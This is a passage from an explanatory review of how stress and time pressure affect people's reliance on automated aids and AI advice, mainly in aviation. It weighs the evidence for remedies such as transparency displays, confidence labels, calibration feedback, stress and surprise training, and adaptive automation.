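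The investigator also knows how the flight ended. Mohan and colleagues describe how this knowledge causes hindsight bias, which makes the right choice look more obvious than it was at the time. For example, a setting she highlights in her report was one of dozens on the pilots' screens.

A more basic problem is that accident reports mostly leave out emergencies that ended well. Suppose 1,000 crews face a serious failure, 800 of them are highly stressed, and 1% of crews crash whether stressed or not. Eight of the ten crashes will then involve a highly stressed crew. Someone who read only those ten reports might blame stress, even though it made no difference in this example.

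To find out whether stress matters, researchers would need to compare crews who faced the same failure but had different outcomes. The BEA made a similar comparison for Air France 447, examining more than a dozen other flights on which airliners of the same family had lost reliable airspeed readings. The stall warning had sounded on several of them too, yet those crews kept control. The failure therefore did not make a crash inevitable, but nobody measured how stressed any of the crews were.

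The same problem affects warnings about reliance on automation. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports on a briefing that the General Aviation Joint Safety Committee published on 16 November 2026. General aviation covers most flying outside the airlines and the armed forces, including private flights. The briefing is about accidents in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, water or an obstacle. About 40 of these accidents happen in a typical year, and about half are fatal.

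The committee's review found that automation had contributed to some of these accidents and warned that relying too heavily on the autopilot can leave pilots out of practice at flying by hand. An autopilot can also hide a developing problem by holding height and heading while ice builds up or fuel becomes unbalanced. The pilot may then take over an aircraft that is already hard to fly. Some autopilots in small aircraft can't compare their position with the terrain, so they may fly towards a hill.

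In a study of 41 of these accidents, 11 involved a pilot who had been flying by sight and continued into cloud or poor visibility. All 11 were fatal, even though six of the pilots were qualified to fly on instruments. These figures show how dangerous that situation is, but not how many of the pilots were using an autopilot or whether stress or a deadline influenced their choice to continue.

Private pilots do most of their flying in daylight, so the fact that more than 75% of the accidents happened then doesn't mean daylight is dangerous. Similarly, we can't use the number of accidents with an autopilot engaged to judge whether autopilots raise the risk unless we also know how often pilots use them safely. Some pilots who fly into cloud by mistake probably survive because they switch on the autopilot, which keeps the wings level while they turn back. A review of accidents would not include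 those flights.

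## What reduces misplaced reliance under pressure?

A remedy for misplaced reliance has to help people follow an aid when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Getting them to rely on it less isn't enough, because reliance sometimes helps. Captain Sullenberger relied on his aircraft's automatic protections when he landed on the Hudson, and he would have been worse off without them. The remedy also has to work for people who are frightened or short of time, but researchers have tested most proposed remedies on people who were neither.

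In a test under a deadline, making people answer before they saw the advice limited the rise in over-reliance but slowed them down. Giving people technical facts about a machine can weaken stereotypes about it, but this approach still needs to be tested under a deadline.

### Showing the aid's reasoning

People in a hurry may accept an automated aid's bad advice because checking it takes too long. A display that shows how the aid reached its answer might help by making checks quicker. Tatasciore and Loft tested this in 2024. Participants had either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject an aid's recommendation of which uncrewed vehicle to use for each mission.

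With 12 seconds instead of 25, people used the aid less accurately and reported a higher workload. Showing more of the aid's reasoning improved accuracy overall, but it didn't offset the harm done by the shorter limit. As a hypothetical example, suppose people are right on 80% of missions with 25 seconds and 70% with 12, and the fuller display adds five percentage points in both cases. The shorter limit still lowers accuracy by ten points, but the display is worth having because it raises hurried people's accuracy from 70% to 75%.

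*Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar version of the task. The vehicles differ in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them, and conditions such as rain change these values. The basic display shows how much weight the aid gives each factor. The fuller display adds bar charts of the aid's calculations, so a user can see, for example, that it has left out the rain.

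Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of their group's experiments and found that the fuller display made people more accurate and lowered their workload. Accuracy improved because people accepted more of the right advice, but they did not reject more of the wrong advice, and they were more inclined to agree with the aid in general.

If an aid is right on 80 missions out of 100, and an operator accepts 85% of its right answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones, she gets 68 + 12 = 80 missions right. If the fuller display raises her acceptance of right answers to 90% but doesn't change how often she rejects wrong ones, she gets 84 right but still accepts eight of the aid's 20 wrong answers.

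Explaining an aid's advice can lead people to check it less. In *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*, people could verify the aid's advice with a calculator, at a financial penalty. They verified more often, and rejected more wrong advice, when mistakes carried a larger penalty. A display that explained the advice more fully made them verify less but didn't make their decisions more accurate. Perhaps its bar charts made the advice look as if someone had already checked it.

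*Calibrating reliance on automated advice* describes an experiment in which people whose trust was inappropriate received feedback to take their time and check the display carefully. That instruction would be hard to follow with 12 seconds left.

### Showing how sure the aid is

A confidence label such as "high" or "low" takes less time to read than three bar charts. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, 2026) gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles. People answered each puzzle, saw a simulated AI's answer labelled with high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their own. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points over people's first answers when the label was a good guide (high confidence in a right answer or low confidence in a wrong one), but by only 2 points when it was misleading.

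The study involved no deliberate pressure. People worked on their own devices, and Fregosi and colleagues describe no deadline or stressor.

They also use "calibrated" in an unusual way. Normally it describes an AI's record over many cases: if answers marked 90% confident are right 90% of the time, the AI is well calibrated. Fregosi and colleagues instead judge each answer separately, so every confident mistake counts as miscalibrated. Consider an AI that gives 100 answers and keeps its promises exactly:

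| Label | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence (should be right 90% of the time) | 72 | 8 |
| Low confidence (should be right 60% of the time) | 12 | 8 |

Twenty of these answers, the 8 confident mistakes and the 12 hesitant right answers, would count as miscalibrated in the puzzle study, even though the AI's confidence exactly matches how often it is right. The 20-point gain therefore comes from puzzles where the AI was confident on every right answer and hesitant on every wrong one, which no real system can guarantee. Designers should expect a smaller benefit from improving an AI's confidence scores.

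The table also shows how a user can misuse accurate confidence labels. If she rejects everything marked "low", she avoids 8 mistakes but discards 12 right answers, so she gains only if she would get more than 60% of those cases right herself. Pilots in a 2006 experiment by McGuirl and Sarter made this mistake when deciding how to handle ice on the aircraft. Those who saw the aid's current confidence were less prone to automation bias than those who knew only its overall reliability, but many of them said they always disagreed with low-confidence advice, even though some of it was correct.

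Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024), in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, found that students did no better overall with confidence labels in the vehicle task than without them. Of 131 students, 67 saw whether the aid was "somewhat" or "highly" confident and 64 did not. When the aid was only somewhat confident, students who saw the labels rejected more of its wrong advice but also more of its right advice, took longer and felt a higher workload. A clock showed the time remaining on each mission, but the researchers did not vary the time limit, so the experiment did not test whether labels help more when time is short.

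Labels that overstate an aid's ability can increase misuse. *Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) reports a misuse rate of 41% with an overconfident AI, against 28% in the comparison group. Only about a quarter of the overconfident AI's users recognised that it was overconfident.

People can learn to correct for an AI's misleading confidence, given enough feedback. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) asked 200 people to judge from an AI's stated confidence whether its answer was right, and told them after each of 50 trials whether it was. With an overconfident AI, people's accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten trials to 87% in the last ten. When the AI's confidence was reversed, so that high confidence meant a likely mistake, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of people never really learned the pattern.

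The whole session took only about nine minutes. But a radiologist may wait months to find out whether an AI was right, and sometimes never finds out. The participants in this experiment also weren't under threat or short of time, and a correction learned in calm conditions might be one of the first things a person drops under stress.

### Correcting people's view of themselves

Since reliance depends partly on self-confidence, another approach is to make that confidence more accurate. Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Are You Really Sure?*, first compared three ways of doing this with 241 people who predicted strangers' incomes from short profiles, without any AI:

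- **Thinking of the opposite:** before rating her confidence, a person gave reasons why her answer might be wrong. This improved the match between confidence and accuracy, but people found it more demanding.
- **Betting:** she staked up to ten coins on her answer. This did not reliably improve the match.
- **Feedback:** she made 20 practice predictions and learned whether she had been right, and whether she had been too confident or not confident enough. This improved the match without making the later task feel harder.

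The researchers then had 117 people make predictions with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Of these, 57 had the feedback session first and 60 did not. The feedback group rejected less of the AI's correct advice than the other group did, but accepted just as much of its wrong advice.

Even the first of these results may have little to do with reliance. Ma and colleagues counted any final answer that differed from a correct AI's as under-reliance. But someone who gets better at predicting incomes will agree with a correct AI more often even if she ignores it. The feedback group had just made 20 extra predictions and been given the correct answers, and they were already more accurate before they saw the AI's advice. The two groups did not reliably differ on a stricter measure, how often people ended up right after first disagreeing with the AI.

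*Beyond Awareness* (Cau and Spano, 2025) gives more reason for doubt. In its main experiment, 159 people went through a similar feedback session and then made 20 more predictions, some with an AI and some without. Those without an AI became neither more accurate nor better calibrated. Those with one improved, but Cau and Spano attribute this to people agreeing with the AI too readily and matching their confidence to the AI's.

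An earlier experiment by the same two researchers may explain why this approach does so little to reduce over-reliance. About 91% of the 128 participants were overconfident, and less than 1% were underconfident. A correction that works on such a group mostly lowers people's self-confidence, which should make them follow the AI more. That would reduce under-reliance but could slightly increase over-reliance. Anxious trainees might respond quite differently.

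None of these experiments used stress or a deadline. Ma and colleagues advise against thinking of the opposite when decisions have to be quick. Feedback is more promising for urgent work because people receive it beforehand, but it is unclear whether people who judge themselves accurately when calm still do so in an emergency.

### Practising under stress and surprise

Training can instead address the stress itself. In stress exposure training, people learn what stress does to them, practise coping techniques such as controlled breathing, and then do the task under gradually increasing pressure. It grew out of a clinical method called stress inoculation. *The Effect of Stress Inoculation Training on Anxiety and Performance* (Saunders et al., 1996) pooled 37 studies of that method with 1,837 participants and found that it reduced anxiety and improved performance under stress.

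This evidence is stronger than the evidence for any of the displays in one respect, because it comes from people who were actually under stress. But the outcomes were anxiety and performance, and neither shows whether people used an automated aid correctly. A calmer operator might have the spare attention to check a warning, but might also feel comfortable enough to skip the check.

Emergencies in a simulator rarely surprise pilots. A pilot who knows that today's session covers engine failures is spared the hardest part, which is working out what has gone wrong. In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events*, Landman and colleagues (2018) trained two groups of ten pilots to handle aircraft control problems. One group practised in a predictable way, while the other faced varied, unpredictable problems. When both groups were then surprised with a new problem, the second group applied their training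 better. The test took place in the same simulator soon after training, so it doesn't show whether the benefit lasts or carries over to real flight.

In 2020, Landman and colleagues also tested a routine for managing startle, in which pilots learned to calm down, observe, outline the problem and then take the lead. Pilots who had learned it made better decisions in the test scenarios, but their immediate responses were worse. That trade-off is probably worthwhile at cruising altitude, but it would be a bad one for a pilot startled just above decision altitude, who has only seconds to act. Pilots therefore also have to learn when to skip the routine.

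These experiments tested how pilots handled an aircraft, so it is an inference that they would also rely on automation more wisely. The inference is reasonable for a crew like Air France 447's, who needed to understand what had failed before deciding which instruments to believe. It is weaker for Asiana 214, where the captain had misunderstood the autothrottle.

### Dividing the work differently

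Designers can also change who does what, and when. Vogl, D’Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, a review for the US Army, distinguish three arrangements:

- **Static automation** does a fixed set of tasks. A pilot can turn an ordinary autopilot on or off, but it doesn't take on more work because she is struggling.
- **Adaptable automation** lets the pilot choose how much it does, for instance more during a busy descent and less in cruise.
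- **Adaptive automation** makes that choice itself, using the phase of flight, the pilot's performance, or signals from her heart, eyes or brain.

Adaptable automation keeps the pilot in charge, but she has to make an extra decision when she has the least attention to spare. Vogl and colleagues point out that this can disrupt pilots who are already overloaded. It was also a problem for the missile planners who said afterwards that they had been too pressed to think of using their aid. People don't necessarily choose well when they are calm, either. In one of the 2025 vehicle experiments, 88 people could decide on each mission whether to see the aid's full reasoning. Twenty-one never asked for it and 12 always did, and having the choice did not make the group more accurate.

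In principle, adaptive automation removes that decision, but the evidence for it is thin. Among 2,555 search results, including many duplicates, Vogl and colleagues found 13 studies that had applied adaptive automation in aviation. Most of the other papers that passed their screening were reviews or design proposals.

*AdaptiveCoPilot* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that adjusts its help to a pilot's mental load. Eight licensed pilots worked through part of a Black Hawk helicopter's preflight checklist in virtual reality, wearing a sensor that measures blood oxygen in the front of the brain. Software used the signal to class their working memory, attention and perception as underloaded, overloaded or about right. A language model then chose what help to give. An overloaded pilot might see only a ghostly hand pointing at the next switch, while an underloaded one got text and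 speech as well.

Judging by their brain signals, the pilots spent more time in the "right" state for working memory with this system than with a paper checklist and error alerts, but they also made about 55% more errors (p = 0.02). The abstract reports shorter completion times, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.30). Wen and colleagues suggest that the guidance may have made pilots complacent, whereas the checklist forced them to concentrate.

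The experiment had only eight pilots, so none of this is conclusive. It also left out the hardest parts of the problem. The simulated helicopter was on the ground, the system changed only what the pilots saw and heard, and nobody recorded whether the pilots followed bad guidance.

### Handing control back at the wrong moment

An automated system that can take over a task can also hand it back at the worst moment, as Air France 447's autopilot did. Adaptive automation would not have solved this problem, because a system can keep a task for an overloaded pilot only if it can still do the task.

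Adaptive systems can also get the timing wrong by misjudging the pilot's workload. Activity in the front of the brain tends to rise as work gets harder, but Wen and colleagues cite evidence that it falls again once the load exceeds what a person can handle. A low reading can therefore come from a bored pilot or an overwhelmed one. The classifiers in AdaptiveCoPilot are meant to distinguish the two states, but a system that classified an overwhelmed pilot as bored would give that pilot more work.

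AdaptiveCoPilot is also limited by speed, because its software analyses the brain signal in ten-second stretches. That may be fast enough when a pilot has too much to do during a long descent, but it is far too slow when a pilot hears a bang just above the decision altitude.

Vogl and colleagues recommend ample warning before a handover and a clear signal of who has control and why. For example, a system that detects its sensors becoming less reliable could prompt the pilot to put her hands on the controls while it is still flying the aircraft. This has no drawback when the trouble builds up slowly, as ice on a wing often does. When a sensor fails suddenly, there is no time for a warning, and the outcome depends on whether the pilot can fly the aircraft herself.

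### Keeping the skill to take over

Pilots usually practice manual flying to preserve their skill, but the practice is also relevant to how they rely on automation. In Prinzel's experiment, only the less confident participants handed a task over to automation when the workload was heavy. A pilot who regularly flies by hand has a better basis for deciding whether to hand over a task, because she has recently seen how well she does it herself and can do it if the automation fails.

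The second benefit depends on what the pilot practises. Flying by hand in clear weather at low altitude may raise her general confidence while teaching her little about handling an aircraft at 35,000 feet with unreliable airspeed, and such confidence could be worse than doubt. Practice should therefore include the conditions in which automation tends to disconnect, and she should get feedback on her performance.

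Vogl and colleagues recommend that automation periodically return control to pilots to keep them engaged during long automated stretches. An adaptive system is well suited to this because it can choose a quiet period, whereas pilots now usually fly manually when something breaks. The evidence for this approach is mostly about what happens to people who don't practise, so it is still an inference that regular manual flying helps frightened crews use automation better.

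### What each remedy costs

Every remedy takes time or attention from something else. Some of that cost falls in advance and some in the emergency:

| Remedy | Cost beforehand | Cost in the moment |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the aid's reasoning | Learning to read the display | Attention to the charts, though practised users often decide faster |
| Confidence labels | Checking the labels against the aid's record | A glance, then longer decisions when confidence is low |
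| Answering before seeing advice | Almost none | About 14 seconds per puzzle in the timed alien experiment |
| Thinking of the opposite | Almost none | Considerable mental effort |
| Feedback on self-confidence | Practice cases with known answers | None |
| Stress and surprise training | Instructors and simulator time | None, or several seconds if it teaches a calming routine |
| Adaptable automation | Learning the settings | An extra decision when the person is busiest |
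| Adaptive automation | Fitting sensors and testing the software | Noticing each change and working out what it means |
| Manual flying practice | Simulator sessions, or a higher workload on ordinary flights | None |

When deadlines are very short, the remedies that add little or no time (last column) have an advantage, even where the evidence for them is indirect. For a pathologist with a long list of slides, by contrast, fourteen extra seconds on each of 100 slides adds about 23 minutes. A laboratory could accept that delay, or use the extra time only on samples close to the 25% threshold, where a wrong estimate changes what happens next.
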